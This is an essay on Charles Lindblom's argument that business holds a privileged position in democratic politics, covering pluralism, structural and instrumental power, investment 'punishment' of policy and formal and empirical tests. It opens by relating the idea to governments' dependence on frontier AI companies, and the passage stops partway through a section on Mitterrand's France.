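# The privileged position of business: Lindblom's revision of pluralism and its application to frontier AI companies

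## Postwar pluralism and why Lindblom came to doubt it

In the 1970s, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom (1917–2018) argued that business holds a privileged position in democratic politics, with a role in government unlike that of any interest group. Elected officials need companies to invest and employ people, so they look after business whether or not any company lobbies them.

The claim now bears on frontier AI companies, the firms (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These firms spend very large sums on chips and data centres, and many governments want that spending at home. Chesterman writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that a government that regulates AI too little may expose its citizens to risk, while one that regulates too much may limit innovation or drive it elsewhere. *AI's Economy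 and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* adds that AI's computing needs have concentrated capital and so given the technology sector a stronger interest in capturing its regulators. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined the leaders of the Group of Seven at their 2026 meeting and were treated as peers, in the view of The Star's opinion piece *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026). The invitation is weak evidence that governments depend on these firms, since heads of government also invite people they only want to hear from. Still, it is the sort of thing Lindblom was trying to explain, and his explanation began as a correction to pluralism, a theory he had helped to build.

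### Power spread among many groups

Pluralism is the view that power in a democracy is spread among many competing groups, none of which dominates across issues. It developed partly as a response to Marx. Manley (1983), in *Neo-Pluralism*, cites Arthur Bentley, who in 1908 compared American society to a sphere that could be cut by any number of planes. Each plane, such as race, religion or language, divides the same people differently, and Bentley thought no single division, including class, could adequately describe the whole society. In 1951 David Truman used overlapping group membership to explain why class appeals had so little success with groups such as Catholics.

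Lindblom and his Yale colleague Robert Dahl gave this view its most careful postwar form. Their *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953) compares markets, hierarchy, bargaining and polyarchy as ways a society can coordinate what people do. Polyarchy is their word for existing democracies, which have competitive elections and broad political rights but fall short of full popular control. For *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He asked who had got their way and found that largely different people were influential in each field.

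Pluralists accepted that influence was unequal but claimed, as Manley summarises it, that the inequality was "noncumulative", meaning that most people have some political resource and no single resource, including money, confers excessive power. By 1967 Dahl was also recommending such a system, arguing that it tames power, wins consent in the long run and settles conflicts peacefully.

### Bargaining and small steps

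Lindblom himself was interested in whether this bargaining produces sensible policy. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), he imagines an official responsible for inflation. Nobody has the knowledge or time to rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each is worth how much of every other. Nor could anyone compare every possible policy, from abolishing prices and markets to removing all public controls, to find the one that best serves those values. The official instead aims to keep prices level, considers one or two other goals, and disregards most other values for the moment. Lindblom called this method "successive limited comparisons" because the options compared differ only slightly. It is usually called incrementalism, which means making policy by small steps from the present position and correcting mistakes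 in later steps.

An official who works this way ignores most of what matters, but Lindblom argued that other people attend to what the official leaves out. In a passage quoted in *Assessing incrementalism*, he argued that every important interest has its watchdog, and that the push and pull among the watchdogs can secure "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than any attempt to think of everything at once. He called this process partisan mutual adjustment, meaning that participants who each pursue their own aims coordinate by bargaining and reacting to one another, with no central planner. *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) develops the idea at length. The model is the market, where millions of people coordinate their behaviour without intending to.

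The defence holds only if every important interest has a defender and no participant has a standing veto. If no one defends an interest, a small step that harms it draws no complaint and so goes uncorrected. A participant with a standing veto can block any later step that would repair a mistake.

Lindblom did not expect the first condition to be met automatically, and he thought government should strengthen weak bargainers. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* gives the example of talks on livestock farming in which nobody speaks effectively for animals or the natural environment. He was less worried about vetoes. In the 1960s he wrote as though no group had an exceptional bargaining position and a rival group would generally form if one came close, an assumption he later withdrew.

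### The dispute over hidden power

Other political scientists were meanwhile attacking the way pluralists looked for power, in what became known as the community power debate because so much of the research concerned towns and cities. Dahl had studied decisions, but a decision comes only after somebody has raised an issue. E. E. Schattschneider had already objected in 1960 that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz built on his work in 1962 with the notion of a non-decision, a matter that never reaches the agenda, to the benefit of those whom open debate would threaten.

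Pierson argues in *Goodbye to Pluralism?* (2015) that that notion conflates two mechanisms. One is agenda control, in which rules or leaders keep a subject from coming up. The other is anticipated reaction, in which the weaker side never raises an issue because it expects to lose or suffer retaliation. Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in American cities provided a well-known example of anticipated reaction. East Chicago, Indiana, acted against air pollution in 1949, but neighbouring Gary, which U.S. Steel had built, waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the company's reputation for power. Steven Lukes went further in 1974, arguing that the powerful may shape what other people want or believe possible, in which case there is no grievance to suppress.

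The pluralist Nelson Polsby replied that direct conflict comes closest to an experimental test of who can affect outcomes, and that critics who inferred power from the absence of conflict could do so in any case they liked. Pierson answers with an argument from the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi. The more unequal two sides are, the less likely they are to fight in the open, so a researcher who studies only open fights will mostly see well-matched opponents and conclude that power is dispersed. This seriously weakens the pluralists' evidence, but it doesn't establish who holds the hidden power, and Polsby's demand for observable evidence of that was fair. The critics needed to explain why officials would leave certain matters alone without being told to.

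### The 1976 preface

Lindblom, who had begun as an economist, came to think that the reason lay in the economy. In 1976 he and Dahl reissued *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* with a long new preface that retracted part of what they had taught. They had regarded business groups as playing the same role as other interest groups, which they now called "a continuing error in social science". The role of businessmen, they wrote, was "qualitatively different from that of any interest group" and much more powerful. Government cannot order companies to perform the tasks on which the public depends, so it has to induce them.

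Dahl and Lindblom also reconsidered economic inequality. In the preface, they argue that people can use wealth and income to influence government, so a more equal politics requires a more equal distribution of both. Manley connects their change of mind with Vietnam, Watergate, inflation and unemployment. Dahl and Lindblom themselves complained that the American system had been "sluggish and feckless" about problems it had faced for decades, such as poverty, racial inequality and health care. In 1953 they had expected Americans to take up the valid parts of socialist thought. That did not happen, and in 1976 they blamed an "irrational commitment" to private ownership.

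Dahl and Lindblom kept much of the old theory. They still believed that democracy needs autonomous groups, and they refused to cure inequality by centralising power. They called for "major structural reforms" but expected to achieve them through existing institutions, by taking small steps more often and removing some of the vetoes that block them. They described incremental change as a way of "smuggling" reform into society.

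Pierson says that Dahl and Lindblom "essentially defected to the side of their previous critics". Manley, who writes from the standpoint of Marxist class analysis, thinks they stopped halfway, and the text of the preface supports his reading. He also objects that if business holds a special position in bargaining, reformers can hardly count on more of the same bargaining to remove it. Dahl protested in 1982 that pluralists had never supposed all groups to be equal. That is true but does not answer the objection, because mutual adjustment can work among unequal groups, but not easily when one group is always able to block the others. Manley's own alternative is hard to test. He holds that the state exists to protect private property, but he allows that it may regulate or even expropriate individual capitalists when they endanger the system as a whole, so it is hard to think of a policy that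 would count against his theory.

### Structural and instrumental power

The 1976 correction depends on a distinction between two ways a company can influence government. Instrumental power is influence gained through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donations, hiring officials and supplying expertise. Structural power is influence that comes from others' dependence on a firm's economic decisions, whether or not the firm lobbies. Lindblom wrote in 1977 that an official who understands this dependence "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" into favouring business. Officials can foresee that a policy business dislikes may reduce investment and jobs, an effect later called automatic punishment.

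Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, gives an example of structural power in Brandenburg, a German state of about two and a half million people where Tesla built a car factory with 12,000 planned jobs. The state's social democratic leaders took on the rezoning, permits, roads and water supply the plant needed. The economy minister, who saw a unique chance for Brandenburg to catch up economically with Bavaria, posted photographs of the site from his plane. But the state's dependence on Tesla had limits. Environmental tests and objectors' appeals kept the permits provisional into early 2022, and production missed its planned start of July 2021.

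The oil company Mobil offers an example of instrumental power. Through the 1970s it paid for a long series of opinion pieces in American newspapers. In an account of its own public affairs work, Mobil (1981) cited a survey in which readers of its "Observations" pieces had moved towards the company's views on several energy issues, while non-readers remained less favourable. It also cited a study that matched changes in *The New York Times* editorials with positions the company had argued, but conceded that it could not prove the connection. Because a public affairs department has reason to exaggerate its success, the account is better evidence that Mobil tried to influence opinion than that it succeeded.

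The two kinds of power call for different remedies. A ban on corporate donations and advocacy would have stopped much of what Mobil was doing, but it would not have changed Brandenburg's wish for 12,000 jobs.

### The reception of *Politics and Markets*

Lindblom set out the full argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977), which treats business leaders as something like a second set of public officials. The American Political Science Association gave the book its Woodrow Wilson award. Michael Walzer, in The New York Review of Books, called it enlightening and wrote that the study of interest groups as a whole now looked like "an elaborate way of missing the point". A critical response, *Politics, Markets and Rationalistic Imbroglios* (1982), begins with the remark that a muddy pool can pretend to any depth.

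Mobil also replied, taking out a large advertisement on the opinion page of *The New York Times* on 9 February 1978 to distance itself from the book. According to Blokland, Mobil did not engage with Lindblom's ideas in the advertisement and only expressed worry that a Yale professor held them. Lindblom asked the newspaper for space to respond, but learned that he would have to buy it, as Mobil had, and could not afford to. The advertisement did, however, bring the book a good deal of publicity. Exxon had been discussing funding for environmental policy research at the Yale institute Lindblom directed, but broke off contact after the book came out. It gave no explanation, so its motive is unknown. Both episodes concern instrumental power and illustrate how unequal the means of being heard can be. They have no bearing on the more original half of Lindblom's argument, which is about investment.

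The more probing objections came from reviewers who looked beyond the United States. Cedric Sandford, writing in 1979, thought the claim would seem odd to a British reader, since British unions appeared to control output and employment as much as business did. Alan Wolfe made a similar point about strikes and communist parties in Italy and France. Blokland believes that later events proved Lindblom right, citing the fall in British union membership from 13 million in 1979 to 6.4 million in 2021. That fall does show that the unions lost, but it also suggests that business had a stronger rival in Britain in 1979 than in 2021, which is more consistent with a privilege that varies than with a fixed one.

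In his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Lindblom called conventional scholarship on American politics "seriously defective" and, as Manley reports, asked colleagues to bring radical theories "in from the cold". Few did so, and Lawrence Jacobs and Joe Soss, in a passage reprinted in Good Authority's *When political science counted*, partly blame senior figures such as Gabriel Almond for ridiculing such work as the product of a "soft left". Blokland puts more weight on the market-friendly mood of the 1980s, when scholars, like almost everyone else, lost interest in the power of business.

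## Lindblom's argument: business as a second set of public officials

Walzer, reviewing *Politics and Markets* in The New York Review of Books, took its central question to be why every liberal democracy is also a market society. No country has ever both elected its government freely and planned its economy, though one can imagine such a country. This is partly because liberals historically defended both markets and limits on the state as ways to protect personal liberty. Lindblom raised a less flattering possibility, that polyarchies keep private enterprise because they are not democratic enough to do anything else. He gives most of his reasons for taking that possibility seriously in Chapter 13, "The Privileged Position of Business".

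### The argument step by step

Lindblom wrote the chapter as continuous prose, but the reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. In a market society, private firms decide most of what the country produces, how many people have work and where new investment goes.
2. These decisions are public functions, because jobs, prices, growth and living standards depend on them.
3. Government can forbid firms to do certain things, but it cannot command them to produce, hire or invest. It has to induce them.
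4. Voters turn against officials who preside over unemployment, inflation or stagnation.
5. Officials understand all this and want to stay in office.

Conclusion: officials defer to business on much of what it wants, and they do so before any company lobbies them.

Lindblom thought that business managers resemble public officials, though nobody elects them, because their choices largely determine the structure of an economy. Many economists would object that firms decide very little, since customers abandon any company that makes the wrong thing. Lindblom answered that customers have only a veto, because they can refuse a product but the manufacturer chooses what to offer them. As Blokland explains, managers must also make choices that sales figures don't settle, such as whether to seek profit now or later, which technology to use, where to build, how to organise the work and how much to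 pay themselves.

The Brandenburg case shows the difference between inducement and command. The state could refuse Tesla a permit, but no law allowed it to order anyone to build a car factory. So its leaders took on tasks that included clearing 300 hectares of forest and moving a railway station two kilometres. One member of the public, commenting on a tweet by the economy minister, was surprised that the minister had told an interviewer of Elon Musk's promise to respect German labour law, which any company in Germany has to obey anyway. The anecdote is slight, but presenting a legal obligation as a promise makes the minister sound like someone who needs a favour.

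Lindblom concluded that public affairs in market societies are "in the hands of two groups of leaders", and that "government leadership must often defer to business leadership". The two groups do some of their bargaining in meetings without citizens present, but they do more of it tacitly, as officials and executives each work out what the other will accept. Critics of pluralism had lacked an explanation of why officials leave some matters alone without being told to. Tacit bargaining provides one that doesn't require a conspiracy or depend on officials liking businessmen.

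Lindblom expected government and business to quarrel, and he did not think business always got its way. He treated business's privilege as something that could grow or shrink, and he thought government had been gaining authority over business, very slowly, for several decades. Blokland points out that deregulation and privatisation soon reversed this trend.

### Why the need for inducement carries the most weight

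Lindblom's third premise, that firms will not do their job unless government adds something to what their customers pay, sets business apart from other groups on which the public depends. A government would also lose votes if farmers, nurses or power-station workers stopped work, but that dependence does not give them a privileged position. Lindblom ridiculed the idea that buying and selling alone could motivate production on a modern scale, writing that "on so slender a foundation no great productive system can be established". Governments have always supplied more, including commercial law, transport, schooling, tariffs, tax breaks and money for research.

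That history is good evidence that governments everywhere help business, but much weaker evidence of how much help business needs. Hardly any investment would take place without courts to enforce contracts, whereas a company may accept a subsidy for a plant it would have built anyway. Lindblom's premise that business needs government help therefore holds for courts but is uncertain for subsidies. His conclusion that business has a privileged position depends on benefits like subsidies, since nobody regards contract law as a special favour to corporations.

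Officials face the same uncertainty, and it may be enough to make them defer. A company knows its investment plans better than any minister does, and it has reason to exaggerate how easily a new rule would upset them. According to Blokland, executives who want to stop a reform need only point out that it will harm business. It is sensible for a minister to be cautious even when the threat is empty, because ignoring a real one may lose the minister a factory and then an election, and a minister who gives in to an empty one will probably never find out. But this version of the argument depends on what officials believe about investors, and they could be wrong for years at a time.

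Lindblom's claim is also hard to test. He wrote that business leaders do not get everything but "get a great deal", and that recession or stagnation follows when they do not get enough. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, reviewing the book in 1978, compared this to Catch-22, because democracy suffers if business gets its way and the economy suffers if it does not. The claim is hard to test because of the word "enough". If a reform that business opposed passes and the economy thrives, a defender of Lindblom can always reply that business already had enough. Ruling out that reply would require specifying in advance which concessions firms need. Lindblom described the mechanism of punishment more fully in a 1982 article that likens the market to a prison. His pluralist critics collected cases in which business lost.

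Lindblom believed the premise firmly enough to base his remedy on it. In McNaugher's summary, government would guarantee companies' profits in return for more control over the companies, much as it does with defence contractors.

### Grand issues and secondary issues

Business and government argue in public all the time, about tax rates, safety rules, tariffs and much else. Lindblom called these secondary issues, and he accepted that on them many groups compete and business can be beaten. Grand issues concern the basic economic order. Manley lists the ones that Lindblom thought business normally keeps off the agenda:

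- the private enterprise system itself
- a high degree of autonomy for corporations
- the existing distribution of income and wealth
- close consultation between business and government
- the restriction of union demands to what is compatible with profit

How much a car plant may emit is a secondary issue. Whether its managers alone should decide if the plant stays open is a grand issue, and in most countries no candidate for office raises it. Executives and officials share an interest in leaving such questions alone because their positions depend on the existing arrangement.

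A researcher who counted wins and losses in legislatures would therefore count only secondary issues. They might find that business lost half the time and conclude, as the early pluralists did, that its power was ordinary. Lindblom's distinction explains how business could lose that often on secondary issues and still hold a privileged position.

It also brings a risk, since a defender could call any issue on which business loses "secondary" after the fact. Lindblom's list gives some protection, because a defender cannot call an item on it secondary. Business had already lost on one of those items in the late 1940s, when Britain's Labour government directly challenged private enterprise by nationalising the coal mines and the railways. Lindblom thought that Americans considered a narrower range of political opinions than Western Europeans did, so the British case does not refute him. But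 it does show that grand issues can reach the agenda of a polyarchy, and that they are kept off it to varying degrees.

### Circularity

Lindblom was struck by how seldom voters want things that business opposes, though the argument so far has assumed that they do. He wrote that electorates nowhere pressed for central planning or much greater equality of wealth, and he called it extraordinary that "masses of voters vote very much like their elites". He suspected a problem he called circularity, in which citizens are supposed to control business through the government they elect, but business helps to form the preferences they express when they vote.

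Part of this influence is deliberate. Lindblom thought business had three advantages in ordinary politics that no other group could match. It has far more money. It already has an organisation, whereas a citizens' group must find members and funds before it can begin. It also has access to officials. An executive who meets a minister to discuss a new plant can bring up a political request in the same conversation, and Lindblom remarked that neither may notice the change of subject.

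Lindblom thought that business promotes the idea that private enterprise and democracy cannot survive without each other, but that little of this reaches people directly from a company. They hear it in news stories, films, political speeches and conversation. It does not have to change anyone's mind, since it mostly confirms what people have heard from childhood. Many come to see economic institutions "not as institutions to be tested" but as the standard for testing everything else. Social ambition also helps, because people who hope to rise, or hope that their children will, tend to adopt the opinions of those who have most to offer them.

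Lindblom presented circularity as a possibility that needed serious investigation, but his evidence does little to show that it happens. His best observation is that attitudes to sex, marriage, manners and dress had changed greatly, while attitudes to private enterprise had hardly changed. One would expect this if somebody were protecting the economic beliefs, but also if voters in the 1970s had compared their own economies with those of the Soviet bloc and preferred what they had.

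Manley cites a survey, published by Herbert McClosky in 1964, in which ordinary Americans supported economic equality more than elites did. If so, the circularity Lindblom described was incomplete, and something other than public opinion kept redistribution off the agenda. Manley suggests that no election offered voters the choice because both major American parties were firmly committed to capitalism.

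Circularity and dependence also overlap as explanations of business influence. Officials have to choose between voters and investors only when the two want different things. If business had shaped every voter's opinions, officials would never face that choice, and the threat of lost investment would hardly matter. The more voters disagree with business and still fail to get their way, the stronger the evidence for dependence and the weaker the evidence for circularity.

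### What happens to partisan mutual adjustment

Lindblom had defended government by bargaining and small steps for two decades, and he continued to do so in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979). He argued again that nobody can analyse a complex social problem completely, so the choice is whether to do incomplete analysis skilfully or badly. He denied that small steps mean slow change, since a rapid series of them can transform a policy sooner than a grand reform, which may never pass. He blamed the slowness of American government on the number of participants who can veto a step.

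Lindblom also wrote in the article that partisan mutual adjustment is active on ordinary questions of policy but weak or absent on the distribution of wealth, the distribution of political power and the prerogatives of corporations. Opinion on these matters is so uniform that hardly anyone bargains over them, and he attributed much of the uniformity to indoctrination.

Each part of the 1977 argument damages mutual adjustment in a different way. Government's dependence on business investment gives business a standing veto. Suppose a government limits factory emissions and finds after two years that the limit is too loose. An incrementalist would expect the government to tighten it next. If ministers fear that tightening will drive investment away, they won't do it, although they would quickly relax a limit that was too strict. Incremental policymaking then corrects only one kind of mistake.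 In 1977 Lindblom named pollution, energy shortages, inflation, unemployment and the distribution of wealth among the problems on which business could obstruct policy.

Keeping grand issues off the agenda does a different kind of harm. Bargaining can adjust only the interests that somebody raises. If no party, union or agency asks who should control a corporation, nobody takes a first step that later steps could improve on, and the existing arrangement continues without anyone having defended it.

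Circularity weakens the evidence that bargaining is supposed to produce. In 1959 Lindblom had proposed agreement as the practical test of a good policy. People who cannot agree on values may still agree on a measure, and if they do, the measure probably serves several values at once. The test works only if the people who agree have formed their views separately. If one of them has done much to shape the others' views, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the policy is good. Every interest may still have its watchdog, but business will have influenced what some of the watchdogs object to.

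Lindblom's 1979 qualification looks too mild beside his 1977 book. It confines the failure of mutual adjustment mainly to the grand issues, and so leaves the defence of mutual adjustment intact for everyday policy. But he had said in the book that business could obstruct policy on pollution and energy, which are everyday matters. Ordinary bargaining may stay fairly healthy despite circularity and the absence of grand issues from debate, but not if firms can veto policy through their investment decisions, because almost any regulation can affect what they decide to build.

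### Manley's objection from the left

In his 1983 class analysis, Manley called the older theory Pluralism I and what Dahl and Lindblom taught from 1976 onwards Pluralism II. He believed Pluralism II was incoherent. It still needs a rough balance among groups, but Dahl and Lindblom never said how privileged business could become before the theory was false.

Manley also thought that Dahl and Lindblom had mistaken the source of the privilege. Dahl argued in *Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982) that managers, not shareholders, run large corporations, so the question of control comes before the question of ownership. Manley held that owners who do not manage still rule, because managers have to earn them a return. He was also impatient with the complaint that Americans were "addicted" to private ownership. "Where there are addicts, there are pushers", he wrote. He objected, too, that Pluralism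 II lacked a standard of equality. Dahl and Lindblom called for redistribution but also held that inequality is not unjust in itself, and they did not say how much of it they would accept. In his view, they had put the grand issues on the agenda without saying how to settle them.

Lindblom and Dahl each answered Manley in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, and he responded to both in a rejoinder, *Pluralism and Class* (1983). Lindblom had already warned in 1977 against "overestimating the effect of class in retarding a fuller democracy", and when he called in 1982 for radical theories to be taken seriously, he added that he did not consider them superior. Dahl had called class a significant element in political conflict, but only one element, and had argued that a socialist economy could be as decentralised and as full of independent organisations as a capitalist one.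 His *Comment on Manley* (1983) cites work on market socialism and on firms run by their employees, among them the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain. Manley wanted Dahl to choose between socialism and capitalism, but in an exchange of letters with another critic on the left, published as Case and Dahl, Dahl dismissed the view that an economy must be one or the other as a relic of the nineteenth century.

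Lindblom and Manley disagree about whether the privilege comes from private ownership or from leaving production to independent firms, whoever owns them. In an economy of worker-owned companies that sold in a market and decided for themselves whether to expand, the government would still need them to invest and could not command it, so Lindblom's premises would apply almost unchanged. On Manley's account, the main conflict would disappear, because no separate class of owners would be living off the profits. Lindblom examined the nearest real case, Yugoslavia, where workers formally controlled firms that competed in markets, and Walzer describes his treatment as generally sympathetic. Yugoslavia could not settle the question, because the ruling party made the big economic decisions centrally and jailed its opponents, so nobody could observe how elected officials would have treated such firms.

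Manley is right that Dahl and Lindblom left the required degree of equality vague. But Lindblom explains the source of business's privilege more convincingly, because he specifies what officials fear and when they should fear it. If we appeal instead to the class character of the state, we still have to work that out in each case.

### Anderson's distinction

*Politics and Markets* ends with the remark that the large private corporation "fits oddly into democratic theory and vision", and indeed does not fit. Readers have usually taken this as the conclusion of the argument about investment. In *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom*, Anderson (1978) points out that the two claims are logically distinct and suggests that the second may matter more for later work.

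The dependence argument is a causal prediction about how officials will behave when they need firms to invest, and it could turn out to be wrong. The claim about fit is a judgement of legitimacy. Supporters of democracy expect those who exercise power over others to answer to them, but the managers of a large corporation make decisions that can remake a town without answering to its residents.

Either claim can hold without the other. A country of ten thousand small workshops might depend heavily on their combined investment, and its officials might defer to them, even if no single owner had enough power to worry a supporter of democracy. A government might also be able to do without a particular giant corporation and regulate it with confidence, while the company's managers still held unaccountable power over employees and customers. Lindblom blurred the distinction by writing of "business"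 when he explained dependence and of "the large private corporation" when he passed judgement. Proof that governments often defeat business would weaken the first claim but leave the second largely unaffected.

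## The market as prison: how investment is said to punish policy

Firms cannot vote down a law they dislike, so Lindblom's claim that officials defer to them needs a mechanism. He described one in "The Market as Prison", a 1982 article in *The Journal of Politics*. He argued that markets punish governments for many kinds of reform, and that this happens without anyone intending it.

### From a reform to a lost election

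Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates the argument by asking why no party proposes to double the minimum wage overnight. If a government did, a restaurant chain that had planned twenty new branches would recalculate, find that only eight would still make money, and build only those. Builders and oven makers would lose orders and lay people off, and the cooks and waiters the chain would have hired at the other twelve branches would keep looking for work. Thousands of other firms would be making similar calculations at the same time. Unemployment would rise, many voters would blame the government, and the next government would remember what happened.

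Lindblom called the punishment automatic because it requires no conspiracy or political motive. The owner of the chain may have voted for the government and may approve of higher wages, but still won't build a branch that would lose money. Lindblom wrote that people simply minding their own business create "an extraordinary system for repressing change".

The prisoner in the title is policymaking. Officials who have learned which reforms lead to unemployment stop proposing them, so the punishment seldom occurs. If every official in a country had learned this, a researcher would find few reforms and few punishments, and might conclude that business and government got on well.

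Firms respond to their own expected profits, which are a poor guide to whether a policy is worth having. If a pollution rule saves $100 million a year in hospital bills and costs factories $40 million, the country gains, but the factories still have reason to invest less. Voters are also more likely to notice a plant that closed than the illnesses the rule prevented. An economist might still object to the word "punishment", since lost jobs may just be the result of a bad policy, and doubling the minimum wage overnight probably is one. Farrelly similarly argues that a government should press on with a reform when its likely benefits outweigh the likely punishment.

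The size of the reform matters too. In 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants there with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania and found no loss of jobs in New Jersey. Other economists disputed their data, but the study raises the possibility that officials fear punishments that moderate reforms would not bring.

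### Kalecki and Block on business confidence

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki had described part of this mechanism in a 1943 essay on full employment. He asked why many business leaders opposed government spending that could end mass unemployment, even though the extra orders would raise their profits. Kalecki thought they disliked state interference in employment as such, and disliked what governments would spend the money on, particularly public investment and subsidies to consumers. He thought they also feared that lasting full employment would weaken discipline at work, because the threat of dismissal loses its force when another job is easy to find.

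Kalecki's explanation of why business leaders dislike government interference comes closest to Lindblom's argument. If jobs depend on private investment, they depend on what Kalecki called the "state of confidence", and a government has to avoid anything that might shake it. A government that can create jobs with its own spending has much less to fear. Kalecki suspected this was one reason business leaders insisted on balanced budgets. Sawyer (2023), in *Political Aspects of Full Employment*, a reassessment of the essay after eighty years, stresses that Kalecki considered full employment economically feasible under capitalism and expected the obstacles to be political. Kalecki thus believed that government spending could free policy from its dependence on business confidence, but that business would try to prevent this.

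Kalecki's business leaders understand their collective position fairly well. The American sociologist Fred Block, writing as a Marxist, credited them with much less insight in a 1977 essay that Jacobin has reprinted as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. In his view, capitalists know what is good for their own firms but generally have no idea what capitalism needs to survive. "State managers", his term for the people who run the government, have to worry about that. Whatever their ideology, they need a healthy economy, because a slump reduces tax revenue and turns the public against them.

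Block defined business confidence as the sum of many separate judgements about a country. Each firm considers whether the society is stable, taxes will rise and the economy will grow. These judgements are crude because investors do not consider whether a reform would strengthen capitalism in the long run. Confidence may fall after a measure that would have saved them from something worse, and it may rise when a dictator restores order.

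Block traced what happens when a reforming government of the left wins an election:

1. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency.
2. If the government persists, prices rise, the trade balance worsens and money leaves the country.
3. The government imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange.
4. The controls alarm domestic firms, which cut investment, and unemployment and shortages follow.
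5. The government must now either retreat or take over private firms, a step for which it has not prepared its voters.

He called conspiracies against such a government "basically superfluous", since ordinary investment decisions would bring it down anyway. One of his models was Chile under Salvador Allende, which is a poor case for that claim. The Nixon administration worked to damage the Chilean economy and paid Allende's opponents, so nobody can know whether he would have fallen without the plots.

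Any theory of an investors' veto also has to explain why states grew so much in the twentieth century. Block argued that workers pressed for schools, welfare and regulation, and that officials, who gain power when the state expands, often granted part of what they wanted. He also argued that the veto fails in major wars and deep depressions. In a major war, military orders replace private investment and governments control the movement of capital. In a deep depression, investors have already stopped investing and have little left to withhold. Block's account is easier to test than Lindblom's because it specifies when large reforms should pass.

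### What a formal model shows

Lindblom, Kalecki and Block all assumed that investors will cut back if a government redistributes their profits. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, examined that assumption with a mathematical model. They concluded that it is false for a tax already in force but can be true for one that investors only expect.

Suppose a company can earn 10% a year on new investment, and the government taxes profits at 20%, but only when the owners take them out to spend. An owner with a dollar of profit can take it out now and spend 80 cents after tax, or reinvest the whole dollar, take out $1.10 a year later and spend 88 cents after tax. Giving up 80 cents now therefore brings 88 cents next year, the same 10% return as without the tax. The tax makes the owner poorer but leaves the incentive to invest unchanged.

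Now suppose parliament has announced that the tax will start next year. The owner can spend the full dollar today, but reinvesting it still brings only 88 cents, so the owner takes the money out while it is tax-free.

| Tax on profits taken out | Spending given up now | Spending gained next year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in either year | $1.00 | $1.10 | 10% |
| 20% in both years | $0.80 | $0.88 | 10% |
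| None now, 20% next year | $1.00 | $0.88 | −12% |
| 20% now, none next year | $0.80 | $1.10 | 37.5% |

In general, if *r* is the return before tax, *t*₁ the tax rate this year and *t*₂ the rate next year, the owner's return is (1 + *r*)(1 − *t*₂)/(1 − *t*₁) − 1. When the two tax rates are equal, they cancel out and leave *r*, so only a change in the rate affects the decision. The last row of the table gives the reverse case, in which owners who expect a repeal hurry to invest before it happens.

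Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore hold that the state does not depend on capital in a static sense, because with suitable taxes and transfers almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with steady investment. But the state may depend on capital in a dynamic sense, while investors anticipate a policy that has not yet taken effect.

Democracies find it hard to avoid that period. A government can sometimes change a tax rate at midnight on the day it announces the change, but a party that wants a large redistribution normally has to campaign on it, win, draft a bill and get it through a legislature. Investors can read about the plan in the party's manifesto, and they don't have to be sure that the tax is coming. In the example, a 45% chance of the tax is enough to wipe out almost all of the 10% return.

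Lindblom's preferred method of small steps does not avoid this problem. If the tax is already 20% and owners expect it to rise by five points a year, their return falls from 10% to about 3% and stays at or below that level until the increases stop. In the model, one large increase would do no damage if nobody foresaw it, but owners soon come to expect a series of small ones.

The static result is good news for governments that want to redistribute income, but it depends on the exemption for reinvested profits. An ordinary 20% tax on all profits would reduce the return from 10% to 8% for as long as it lasted. The example also assumes that the owner can't invest the dollar in another country, which is much truer of some industries than others. Many policies that business dislikes are rules, which a government can't design to leave returns unchanged. A safety standard that permanently adds to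 the cost of a plant makes the plant permanently less attractive to investors. Przeworski and Wallerstein's argument therefore weakens Lindblom's claim about the distribution of wealth, which he counted among the grand issues, more than his claim about everyday regulation.

### Taxes and investment in sixteen democracies

Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, looked for the mechanism in data from 16 affluent democracies between 1965 and 1984. If governments depend on investment, they should lower taxes on companies when investment is weak. Swank found that low business investment was associated with lower corporate tax burdens. The reductions were larger during economic crises, when weak investment was also associated with cuts in personal income tax.

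The effects were small, however, and Swank concluded that governments have choices. Some governments may have lowered corporate taxes as part of a package that also gave the governing party's core supporters something they wanted, which seems more like bargaining than surrender.

Swank's evidence covers only one part of Lindblom's chain, how officials respond to weak investment. It does not show whether reforms caused the weakness, since investment also falls when oil prices rise or exports slump. A defender of Lindblom could also argue that the effects are small because governments had already dropped any plan that might have seriously damaged investment, but the same argument could explain any small effect.

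Swank's finding that governments conceded more to business during crises appears to conflict with Block's expectation that the investors' veto would weaken in hard times. The two may be describing different kinds of crisis. The recessions after the oil shocks of the 1970s left most private investment in place, so governments still had a lot to lose, whereas by 1933 American investors had largely stopped investing. If this explains the difference, a moderate downturn increases business's influence over policy, and only a collapse reduces it.

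### France, 1981 to 1983

François Mitterrand won the French presidency for the Socialists in May 1981 and tried something close to Kalecki's way out. France had a record unemployment rate of 7.7%, according to Time's *France*, a news report from that autumn, and the new government responded with a budget that raised public spending by 27% and planned a deficit of $17 billion. The government also took over banks and large industrial firms. Its other measures, according to Citéco, the economics museum in Paris, included a 39-hour working week, a fifth week of paid holiday, retirement at 60, a programme of public works and a tax on wealth.

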